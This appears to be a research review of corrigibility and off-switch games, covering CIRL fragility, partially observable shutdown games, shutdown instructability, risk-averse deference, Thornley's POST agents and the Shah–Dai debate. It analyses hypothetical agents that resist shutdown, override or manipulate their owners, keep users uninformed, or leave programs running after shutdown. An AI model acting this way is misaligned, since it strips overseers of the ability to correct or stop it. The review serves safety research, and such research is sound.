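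The number of features in a robot's model of human reward affects how obedient it is. If the robot has ten actions to choose from and the model has one feature, only the actions with the most and the least of that feature could be best for anybody, but with ten features that vary independently, any of the ten actions could be best for someone. In simulations with ten actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model was missing features was less obedient than it would have been with the true model, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a model that is too complex.

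They also found advantages to a simpler way of learning. The ideal robot starts from a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. The simpler robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward weights that make the human's orders so far most probable. Unlike the ideal robot, it always obeys her first order if any weights could make that order best. It also behaves the same if its designers misjudge how error-prone she is. In the noisily rational model, the probability of an order depends only on θ/β, the weights divided by a measure of how error-prone she is, so a wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number and leaves the best action unchanged. A wrong β can change the ideal robot's behavior, because β determines how far her orders can outweigh its prior.

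This robot hears the person's order before it decides what to do, so it can change its estimate to fit. That is why it behaves differently from the robot in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations that kept only its best estimate and never deferred. That robot had to decide whether to let the person choose before it knew what she would choose.

The simpler robot can also test whether its model is bad. It obeys every order for a trial period, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if it had estimated the human's reward from that order alone. With an adequate model, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it finds too many orders it would have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, a robot with a trial period of ten orders did better than one without the test when features were missing, and eventually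 did just as well when none were. The heating assistant would fail the test once its owner had ordered medium a few times. The faulty assistant in the hall would also fail if it faced the same choice repeatedly, because "sweep around them" is never the best order under its formula.

Carey replies by describing a mistake the test can't detect. Suppose the robot's program treats a good action and a bad action as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The human orders the good action throughout the trial. Her orders match the robot's predictions, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down. The test only compares her orders with the robot's model of her preferences, so it can't reveal that the robot has misunderstood what the orders refer to.

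Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This conclusion is more cautious than the claim that a machine uncertain about reward will generally defer.

### When the reward model is right but the game is different

Assumptions other than the reward function can also be wrong. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave) shows that small changes to the off-switch game can make an agent stop accepting shutdown. The game lasts one round, the human in its basic version is rational, and the agent loses no reward by asking her.

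Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other worth 1. It knows neither value. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing for the rest of this round and propose the other action in the next, since it learned from her order only that the first action was bad. If she approves the second action, it can earn up to 99. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting her answer "wait", meaning "not that, but stay on". A rational human who orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait" must think that none of the agent's actions is worth taking, so the agent has no reason to stay on.

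The repair depends on her being rational, which is harder to believe when the agent asks her to approve long plans. If she judges a single step correctly 99 per cent of the time, she gets every step of a fifty-step plan right only about 60 per cent of the time. An agent that knows this will give her vetoes less weight. It could instead ask her about each small action, such as picking up a mug, but this would take up so much of her time that, if her time is worth anything, the agent will start acting without asking. Small steps can also be hard to judge. One reader of the post gave the example of asking a person to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection, when she couldn't know from each bit what they add up to.

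Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured that when these agents fail, they typically pause, wait for more information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the action she has just vetoed. That is true in the researchers' games, where the agent still learns correctly from her veto. But the faulty assistant in the hall learns nothing from it and does what she told it not to do. Failing cautiously therefore depends on the agent having a sound model of reward, which designers can't take for granted.

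The same reader thought the post put too much weight on irrationality. An agent can cope with an irrational person if it knows exactly how she is irrational. The damage comes when the agent is wrong about how she is irrational or about what she might value. Gleave agrees that misspecification is a real problem, but he says that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that to the best of his knowledge CIRL's inventors never believed it solved corrigibility under the assumptions Carey introduced. That is a fair defence of the inventors, but it is less help to anyone who wants an off switch, because people need one mainly when someone has implemented the rest of the system wrongly.

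### What happened when researchers built one

All of these results come from small games. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant in Minecraft, which provides a much larger test of how an assistance-game agent depends on its model of people. Their setup has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier work had fewer than 20.

The training algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by simulating possible continuations and choosing moves that lead to good ones. An assistant can't simulate continuations directly, because it doesn't know what reward an action will bring or what the human will do next. So the researchers trained a neural network to predict both. The network gives a probability for each of ten block types, including air, at each of the 1,100 positions in the building area. It is trained on many games with a simulated human, so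 its interpretation of people's actions comes from that simulation.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight simulated humans. Two learned to maximise reward. Three learned to imitate people from 18 recorded sessions of five people building houses. The other three combined imitation with planning, looking for rewarding actions while staying close to what people tend to do. The table shows both reward maximisers and the best predictor from each of the other two groups. Prediction error measures how poorly a model predicted what real people did when building alone, so lower is better.

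| Simulated human | Prediction error | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The researchers then trained a separate assistant with each of the eight simulated humans and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with simulated humans that combined imitation and planning did best overall. Simulated humans that only imitated predicted single actions well, but their small errors built up and they worked too slowly.

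The PPO model, which approximates the noisily rational human that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed in the off-switch game, predicted real people worst of all the models. People may be closer to noisily rational when pressing a switch, which involves far fewer decisions than building a house, but the result gives designers little reason to rely on that assumption in a complicated task. A poor human model made the Minecraft assistant less useful, but in the off-switch game it could lead an assistant to wrongly override its owner.

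When the best mixture simulated the human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent and saved the human only four actions. The researchers then tested both assistants with 16 real players, each of whom built the same house alone, with each assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. The players rated the imitator 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The sample is small, but the gap between the two assistants is large.

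The players were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections, such as when it had built walls too high. Nobody programmed it to do this. When a player breaks a block at the top of a wall, the assistant learns that the position should probably be empty and changes its predictions for nearby positions. Breaking the blocks there then has a higher expected reward than leaving them. Russell describes this same mechanism, and here it worked with real people in a task with a very large number of goals.

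The players were correcting the assistant about which blocks go where, which it was built to be uncertain about. Every goal it considers possible is an arrangement of blocks, and every house in the tests was one too. Suppose a player wants to build the roof herself. The assistant can't represent that goal, because a correctly placed block earns the same reward whoever places it. If she breaks the roof blocks the assistant has laid, it can only conclude that it was wrong about the roof. The experiment didn't include any players whose real goal, like hers, was outside the assistant's candidates.

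The players also had no off switch. The researchers do mention one incentive for an assistant to interfere with a person. When their PPO assistants failed to learn, they tried a change that looks harmless, rewarding the assistants only for their own blocks instead of for the joint result. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

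### Wider priors and their price

Defenders of assistance games can answer that the agent should consider more possibilities. A co-author of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* takes this view of models of human behaviour, arguing that the agent should stay uncertain between several because nobody can make one exactly right.

A small amount of uncertainty about the right assumption can be enough to make a faulty agent follow a correct order. Suppose the designers had told the faulty assistant in the hall that there was a 1 per cent chance its formula had the wrong sign. Before she speaks, it assigns a probability of 0.5 per cent to the case in which the sign is wrong and she treasures the boxes' contents. Only in that case is "sweep around them" the best order. If the assistant expects her to choose an order at random one time in a hundred, hearing this one raises the probability of that case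 to 50 per cent. Throwing out the boxes then has an expected value of about −11, so the assistant sweeps around them.

The designers had to include the right alternative, even though they didn't need to know that they had made a mistake. Carey argues that to be corrigible in this way, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. The answer also assumes that a true reward function exists, which advocates of norm-following AI dispute.

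The computation required grows quickly as the designers allow for more facts about her. If her tastes consist of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible reward functions, and each further fact doubles that number. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through every pair of policies for the human and the assistant. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of possible reward functions, while the algorithms' running time grows only polynomially. But the number of reward functions still grows exponentially with the number of facts, and no computer could list 10⁴⁰⁰ reward functions.

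AssistanceZero can handle that many possibilities because it never lists them. It stores 11,000 probabilities, ten for each position, and uses a network to estimate the rest. This works because a house is made of separate blocks and the reward just counts them. To use the same shortcut for human preferences, designers would have to find a similar structure in them. Any structure they assume would exclude some preferences, as counting blocks excludes a person's wish to build their own roof. Carey argues more generally that approximations and heuristics would have to be free of bugs and still let the agent learn what matters in every future situation where its values might be wrong. Approximating a wide prior can therefore reintroduce misspecification.

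He prefers to make shutdown depend on far fewer assumptions. He wants a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that detects the shutdown order and overrides everything else. Even if the prior and the reward function are badly wrong, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. The hard-wired assistant has the override but still has an incentive to use the back door. A wider prior would reduce that incentive for the mistakes its designers had thought to include, and the module would have to handle the rest.

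## What else deference depends on: who knows what, and how the agent decides

An assistant may still have a reason to act without its user even if its candidate reward functions include the true one and it interprets her behaviour correctly. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, but in practice an assistant often sees things that its user doesn't. A more capable assistant will probably see more of them.

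### When the assistant knows something she doesn't

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the situation. The assistant can still act, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision, and the two still share a payoff. The human is perfectly rational, and the assistant loses nothing by asking her.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Another program has written code for the job. Legacy code works only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which kind this is. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

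| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The average over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits for her only when the code is modern. When it waits, she still stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other plan does as well, so the best assistant bypasses her half the time even though she makes no mistakes. Bypassing her helps because she can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. If asked on version 1.0, she would veto legacy code that would have worked, because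 modern code would crash her computer.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant's information adds nothing to the human's, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always waits. The original off-switch game is an example. If the human's information adds nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant never waits. This covers the fully updated agent, which has learned the human's preferences, the only thing she knew that it didn't.

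### Better-informed people, less deference

It seems to follow that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, would make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues show that either change can have the opposite effect. In a variation on the file example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| Her version | Type A | Type B |
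|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant to always wait. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the whole number. If the assistant still always waits, she can do better by also allowing the code on version 1.1, which raises the average to 7/6. But if it runs type A code at once and waits only with type B, the average is 8/6. Her extra knowledge is most useful for type B code, which she should stop on version 1.0 and allow on version 1.1. If the assistant waits only with type B, she can use that knowledge without having to account for type A. So the assistant no longer waits for her with type A code because she has become better informed.

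Garber and colleagues get the same pattern when the person ignores what she could infer from the assistant's waiting and decides only on what she has seen herself. Giving such a person more information can even lower the payoff, so an assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

Letting the assistant talk to her first also has mixed effects. If it can tell her everything it has seen, always waiting is optimal again. In the original file example, it would tell her which kind of code it had, she would decide correctly every time, and the average payoff would be 2. But if the assistant can send only a few different messages, adding one can make it wait less. Garber and colleagues give a game in which the assistant sees one of three things. With no messages, its best plan is to always wait, for an average payoff of 7.5. With two messages, it can average 9.75 by using them to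 tell two of its observations apart and acting alone on the third, which can be made as likely as one wants. (With the payoffs they give, always waiting does equally well, but reducing two of the losses by a quarter breaks the tie in favour of acting alone.) With three messages, it can tell her everything, so it always waits.

In all these examples, the assistant acts alone because that is better for the human. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. If she would gladly give up 0.75 to decide for herself, and the payoffs leave this out, the assistant is wrong to bypass her. They also leave open whether such cases are common. The assistant could fix the original file example with a single word, so the problem is more serious when an assistant knows things that it can't explain in time or that she couldn't follow.

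### Stopping at the right time and stopping when told

An assistant that bypasses its user may still shut down whenever it should. Carey and Everitt (2023) distinguish shutting down when it should from shutting down because the user asks in *Human Control*. In their model, the agent first does something that may influence the user. She then either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and it decides whether to comply. Even if it complies, it may not really shut down, because other programs it has created might keep running.

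They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that is the better choice on the human's information, whether or not she asks. In symbols, where I stands for what she has observed and U for her utility, the agent must be certain to shut down whenever

E[U | I] < E[U if it shuts down | I].

Shutdown instructability is stronger. It has three parts:

- Obedience means that the agent shuts down if she asks, even in situations where she wouldn't normally have asked.
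- Vigilance means that she asks whenever her information favours shutdown. The agent has to make sure of this, so it can't use threats or lies to stop her from asking.
- Caution means that shutting the agent down would do no harm on average. Without this requirement, a household assistant could change the locks so that only it could open the front door, and its owner would then have a good reason never to switch it off.

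Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot that some users want to talk to and others want to shut down. One version manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what she asks. Because it has worked out what she wants, it shuts down at the right times, so it is shutdown aligned. But if she only wanted the chatbot to obey her, this version would be worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0.

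They prove that this vulnerability is general. Suppose people's values and behaviour change in a way that leaves them as vigilant as before. An agent is guaranteed to leave them at least as well off as shutdown would, whatever the change, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Shutdown alignment gives no such guarantee but, unlike shutdown instructability, it doesn't require people to supervise the agent all the time.

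### Four demanding conditions

An assistance-game agent aims at shutdown alignment, and Carey and Everitt's Proposition 18 says that it succeeds under four conditions:

1. The agent knows her values for certain by the time it decides. In the boxes example, it would have to be certain that she wants the space, and 96 per cent would not be enough. Clues that are sometimes wrong can never make a Bayesian agent certain.
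2. The agent's decision settles whether it shuts down. This is easy for a program on one computer, but harder for an agent that has handed work to other programs. The condition also fails if she can cut the power herself.
3. She never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better. To meet this condition, she has to be right in fact, and not only on her evidence. In the file example, a user on version 1.0 who stops the code makes the best choice she can, but if the code is legacy, her request costs her 3.
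4. The agent knows everything that influences her request, apart from her values, which the first condition covers. If a neighbour phones to say that some of the boxes are his, the assistant has to know about the call.

Carey and Everitt also prove that a shutdown-aligned agent must, in some circumstances, keep the human vigilant and obey her. They see this as a reason why CIRL can lead to shutdown instructability. The circumstances include uncertainty. If the human might ask for shutdown, or might fail to ask when she should, the agent must always think it possible that shutdown is the better choice.

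However, an agent that meets all four conditions of Proposition 18 has no such doubt. It knows her values and everything she has seen, so it knows in every case whether her information favours shutdown. Since the other result requires the agent to have that doubt, the two can't apply to the same agent, except in the trivial case where she never needs to shut it down and never asks. Together, they therefore don't show that an assistance-game agent will follow instructions. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions of both results hold only in restricted circumstances.

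One of their examples shows why shutting down at the right time isn't enough. An operator wants one of three actions and reports which. The agent can manipulate her first, which gives slightly more utility than leaving her alone, and it believes that this will shift her report by one place. So it manipulates her, corrects her report for the expected shift and takes the resulting action. If her report shifted, this is the action she wanted. If it didn't, the action is wrong and the agent's expected utility is −2/3. An agent that left her alone and did as she said would get 2/3 in either case.

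Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. The algorithm guarantees shutdown instructability if any policy can achieve it, but their definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it instead.

### An agent that would rather not ask

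The case for deference also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Good's theorem about free information covers only agents that maximise expected utility and trust their own updating. Neth argues that other agents may prefer not to learn what people want, and so may have no reason to defer.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth discusses one of these, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility if r(q) = q, while r(q) = q² makes the agent averse to risk.

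In an invented case, the household assistant's owner feels unwell, and the assistant could call a doctor. Calling is worth 0 whether or not she is ill. Not calling is worth 10 if she is fine and −10 if she is ill, and the assistant thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she is fine. She can judge whether she is ill better than the assistant can, but she is wrong one time in ten.

| Choice | Possible results | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(q) = q² |
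|---|---|---|---|
| Call without asking | 0 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Don't call | 10 (30%), −10 (70%) | −4 | −8.2 |
| Ask and do as she says | 10 (27%), 0 (66%), −10 (7%) | 2 | −0.62 |

The last figure is −10 + 0.93² × 10 + 0.27² × 10. An assistant that maximises expected utility asks her, but the risk-averse assistant calls the doctor without asking. It would even avoid overhearing her opinion. If it heard her say that she was fine, its probability that she is fine would rise to 0.79, and it would decide not to call. Before hearing her, however, it rates listening and acting on what she says as worse than calling at once, because there is a 7 per cent chance that she is ill but says she is fine. Neth says that such agents avoid information because they give special weight to the risk that it will mislead them.

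Risk aversion can also make an agent shut down too readily. If the assistant assigned a probability of 0.3 to its owner wanting the boxes gone, the arithmetic would be the same, but the safe option would be to switch itself off, and it would do so without asking her. Such an agent fails to defer in both cases, but it overrides the human only in the doctor's case.

Neth's argument is weaker if the human never makes a mistake. Waiting for her is then at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the truth is, so even a risk-averse agent has no reason to avoid waiting. The agent's decision rule matters once she can give wrong answers.

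Neth also argues that an agent may not trust its own updating. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and so is approximating it. A sufficiently advanced agent would also realise that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. If it gives any probability to such errors, it will do better to refuse free information in some situations.

In the hotel example, suppose Rob is sure that Alice will answer correctly but thinks it might process her answer wrongly and do the opposite. Rob then books the hotel without asking if it thinks the chance of this failure is above about 1.2 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for a misleading answer. A switch that cuts the power is less exposed to this problem because it works whether or not the agent updates correctly.

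Designers could avoid part of the difficulty by building only agents that maximise expected utility. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want AI agents that reflect this, so it would be a significant drawback if agents couldn't. Carey and Everitt assume that the human's utility function already includes any risk aversion. That would let the agent keep maximising expected utility, but it wouldn't capture the kind of risk aversion that Buchak's theory describes or help with doubts about updating.

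### Letting one action identify the goal

Sometimes a person knows what she wants but can't communicate it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study this in a game where a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

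An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. If she wants the low shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either place will do, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. If its prior probability for the low shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side it believes in the low shape with probability

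b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

At b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, she can't get the low shape, however rational the robot assumes she is.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she has thought about how a simpler robot would interpret her. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top to make that clear to the simpler robot, so a block at the side must mean that she wants the low shape. They prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal plan if every goal has its own identifying action and she loses nothing by using it. The plan is also quick to compute, because the time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the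 number of actions open to each player.

The proof assumes she is perfectly rational. Suppose instead that she follows this code only nine times in ten. At b = 0.2, a block at the side raises the probability of the low shape to 0.69, so the robot builds that shape. At b = 0.01, the probability rises only to 0.08, so the robot builds the tall shape whichever one she wanted.

People may also not know there is a code. If b = 0.2 matches how often people want the low shape, the ordinary robot earns 1.6 on average with people who build as if alone. The code-reading robot earns 2 with people who know the code, but only 1.2 with people who don't, because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side and get the low one. So Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right that their robot responds more to what people do, but this doesn't always make it more helpful. They calculated their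 results for the block task without human players.

They use "corrigible" to mean that the human can steer the robot to any goal it considers possible. The game has no off switch. In terms of Proposition 18, their method helps the agent learn the human's values, but it doesn't give the agent her other observations or give her the agent's. The method also assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. Garber and colleagues' results imply that an optimal assistant never needs to wait for the human if she can communicate everything that only she knows.

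### The conditions together

The table sets out what each of these results needs, and what can happen if the condition fails.

| Condition | Result that needs it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, or the agent can tell her all of it | Always waiting is optimal with a rational human (Garber and colleagues) | The agent acts alone on what only it knows |
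| The agent is certain of her values | Shutdown alignment (Carey and Everitt) | It carries on when she would want it to stop |
| The agent's decision settles whether it shuts down | Shutdown alignment | Programs it has created keep running |
| She never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better | Shutdown alignment | Her request is no longer proof that shutdown is better, so the agent may ignore it |
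| The agent knows everything that influences her request | Shutdown alignment | It misjudges when her information favours shutdown |
| The agent thinks shutdown might be the better choice | A shutdown-aligned agent has to keep her vigilant and obey her (Carey and Everitt) | It can shut down at the right times while manipulating and disobeying her |
| The agent maximises expected utility | Free information never makes it worse off (Neth) | If her answers can mislead, it may choose the safe option without asking |
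| The agent is certain that it will update correctly | Free information never makes it worse off | It may refuse to listen to her |
| Every goal has its own identifying action, which costs her nothing, and both players know the code | She can steer the robot to any goal with one action (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac) | The robot builds the wrong shape |

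## How agents with no fixed goal compare

An assistance-game agent needs so many conditions because it defers to people only when it expects deferring to serve its goal. Several researchers have proposed agents that would defer without first working out whether that is best. Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* lists three: a system that follows instructions and interprets them with common sense, the kind of corrigible AI that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has in mind, and the engineer Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which many limited programs share the work that one agent would otherwise do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has also proposed an agent that pursues goals but has no preference about when it shuts down.

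### Told to stop by someone who seems to be wrong

Suppose the household assistant has now found three clues that its owner wants the space in the hall, each right 80 per cent of the time. It is carrying the boxes out when she tells it to put them down and switch itself off. As before, throwing the boxes out is worth 10 or −10 to her, and she is wrong one time in ten. Her order lowers p from 0.99 to 0.91, so the assistant is still about 91 per cent sure that she is mistaken. It estimates that finishing the job is worth 8.3 and stopping is worth 0.

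| Agent | How it chooses | What it does now | Once it has nothing left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance-game agent | Maximises her expected reward | Finishes the job | Overrides her whenever it thinks she has erred |
| Instruction-follower | Does what a sensible person would take her latest instruction to mean | Stops, perhaps after saying why it disagrees | Still stops |
| Christiano's act-based agent | Does what she would want it to do at this moment | Stops, if she wants it to obey even when it disagrees | Still stops, on the same condition |
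| Bounded service | Maximises reward within a short episode | May finish the present step, but has no stake in later ones | The same |
| Thornley's agent | Pursues its goal within each possible length of run, with no preference between lengths | Lets her switch it off | The same |

The instruction-follower stops because it understood "clear the hall" to apply only until its owner changed her mind. In Shah's description, people give such a system a goal by asking. It lets them replace that goal, even though this ends its work on the old one, because it can infer from common sense that they wouldn't want it to interfere. It can believe that its owner is wrong and tell her so, but that belief doesn't decide what it does, so more evidence about the boxes doesn't affect whether it stops.

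The weak point of an agent with no fixed goal is that it also has to interpret "stop". A mover told to stop halfway down the stairs carries the box to the landing first, and nobody objects. An agent with that much freedom to interpret instructions could come to read "stop" as "finish up quickly". Designers could remove that freedom by hard-wiring the response, but then they would have to deal with Carey's back door.

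Christiano's agent is act-based, meaning it considers what its owner would want it to do right now and doesn't work towards some distant outcome on her behalf. At present, she usually wants to stay informed and in control. The agent can therefore be sure that she is wrong about the boxes and equally sure that she wants it to obey. Learning more about her should make it surer that she wants obedience, so it needn't lose its reason to defer.

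An assistance-game agent could reach the same decision if its reward function included her dislike of being ignored and that dislike outweighed the 8.3. The two designs are more similar than their descriptions make them seem, but Christiano's agent learns how she wants it to behave, whereas the assistance-game agent learns which results she wants and works out from them how to behave.

Christiano's act-based agent follows the preferences its user would have on reflection, so it isn't bound to obey whatever she says in the moment. It may ignore a mistaken instruction if she would later be glad it had. Its deference therefore depends on how much she values control for its own sake, and on whether the agent judges this correctly. Byrnes saw act-based corrigibility as an attempt to avoid goal-seeking altogether, but he was not convinced that it succeeds.

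Drexler's services rely on short horizons. Shah imagines a planner that spends an hour producing a plan, and an executor that spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever follows. Each can be goal-directed within its hour. If an executor is rewarded for a clear hall at the end of the hour, it has a reason to ignore an order to stop after thirty minutes. But it has no reason to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, because tomorrow's reward belongs to a different episode. In Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game, an agent that ignored the order to switch off could gain up to 99, while a service whose episode ended with the next round could gain 1.

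The short horizon also limits what a service can do. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that goals that extend at most one step ahead are often corrigible but lead to worse performance, and that existing remedies recover only part of the loss. Dividing long projects between a planner and executors is one way around this limit, but it may bring back some of the danger. If the designers score the planner on how well its plans would achieve a long-term goal, a plan that keeps people from interrupting could score well, even though the planner's own goal covers only the next hour.

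### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley's design keeps the agent's goal but removes any preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters up to its shutdown. The agent still has preferences between trajectories of the same length. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

This example, with invented numbers, shows how this could make an agent leave its off switch alone. Suppose an assistant cares only about clearing boxes and could spend some time guarding the switch.

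| Plan | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 boxes (90% likely) | 10 boxes (10% likely) | 4.6 |
| Guard the switch | 3 boxes (10% likely) | 9 boxes (90% likely) | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser guards the switch, since 8.4 is more than 4.6. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each length of time it might run. If it guards the switch, it gets one box fewer whether it shuts down early or late, so it leaves the switch alone. Its choice doesn't depend on how probable each length is or on whether it thinks its owner is right to want it off.

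The argument works only if resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks it almost always will, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power. One exception he discusses is an agent that accidentally blocks its off switch by building a factory on top of it, because that is the most convenient site. The argument also covers only shutdown. If the owner says "leave the boxes and wash up", the assistant keeps running either way, so it is comparing trajectories of the same length, and an agent that cares about boxes prefers to keep clearing them. POST therefore doesn't provide the rest of what Soares and colleagues asked for, such as tolerating attempts to change the agent's goal.

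Every agent that stops gives up 8.3 by the assistant's estimate. But if the three clues came from one passing mood and should have counted only once, p after her order is 0.4, finishing the job is worth −2, and stopping saves her from a loss. How much value she should give up for that protection depends on how far the designers trust the agent's estimates, and the agent can't decide that for them.

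### Why Shah won't call these designs goals

One could describe each of these agents as pursuing a goal, and Shah gives examples in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. The instruction-follower could be maximising its obedience, short of doing anything that people would reliably judge to be crazy, and the services could be maximising their combined reward over all time. He doesn't want to describe them this way because it invites the old objection that getting the goal even slightly wrong means big trouble.

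He accepts that objection for a machine that can maximise any function its designers give it. An assistant built to maximise the number of orders it obeys would have reasons to stay switched on so it could obey more, to steer its owner towards easy orders, and to search for gaps in its definition of "crazy". An instruction-follower that responds to each instruction isn't searching for ways to raise a score. It can still make mistakes, including serious ones, where its training was poor, but it doesn't look for them. Shah hopes designers could make deference part of how a system reasons, so that it would make no sense to ask what happens if they got its utility function slightly wrong.

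Shah claims only that nobody knows enough to rule out such a system, not that he knows how to build one. His distinction is also hard to check in a trained system, because a program with no utility function written into it might still have learned to search for ways to get a particular result.

### The case for giving an agent a goal

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, replied to Shah's essay with three advantages of goal-directed agents. One is that theory about them already exists, which may eventually let researchers prove things about their safety. Christiano and others would have to invent a theory of corrigibility from scratch, and Dai wasn't sure that one exists. Shah answered that an adequate solution without formal proof would very likely be good enough, and that there isn't time for more. Dai added that theory also helps people think clearly, and that he found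 corrigible agents confusing to reason about. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest drawback of building agents without goals.

Dai next argued that goal-directed agents have an advantage in efficiency. They look for the best way to get results, so their design makes them useful. Other designs have to achieve usefulness and safety separately, and competition may push them back towards pursuing goals. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe isn't efficient once one counts the catastrophe. He hoped developers could be persuaded of this, but he conceded that Dai's point was significant. He also thought economic pressure would probably make a superintelligent system goal-directed by default.

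The third advantage is that an agent with the right goal could, in Dai's view, avoid being misled by the people giving it orders. An agent that always stops when told will also stop for an owner who has been deceived, and it will follow her if her values deteriorate. Shah objected that the goal has to come from people too. Dai suggested that it could come from idealised people, meaning people as they would be with more knowledge and reflection. Shah then asked why real people couldn't choose to defer to the idealised ones. Dai answered that somebody might corrupt them before they had the chance. Shah agreed that a goal-directed AI might solve this problem, and that it wasn't clear the alternatives could.

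Dai thought both approaches were about equally unpromising. In the "stop" case, his third point means that obedience protects the owner from the agent's mistakes but not from her own.

Katja Grace objects that agents without goals may not stay that way. Writing for AI Impacts, she accepts Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but she argues that it could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others. She also points out that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences.

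Grace's example is an assistant that wants its user to have a gym membership, to have a good one and to keep their money. If it weighs these wishes differently from one comparison to the next, it can end up paying for nothing. The assistant prefers money to nothing, so it has a reason to change, even though some strange utility function fits its behaviour. Its makers have a similar reason to change it. Grace guesses that such changes tend to make agents more goal-directed, but she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Shah responded that she was answering a different claim from the one he had meant. Grace had already granted that it is logically possible to build a coherent agent without goals.

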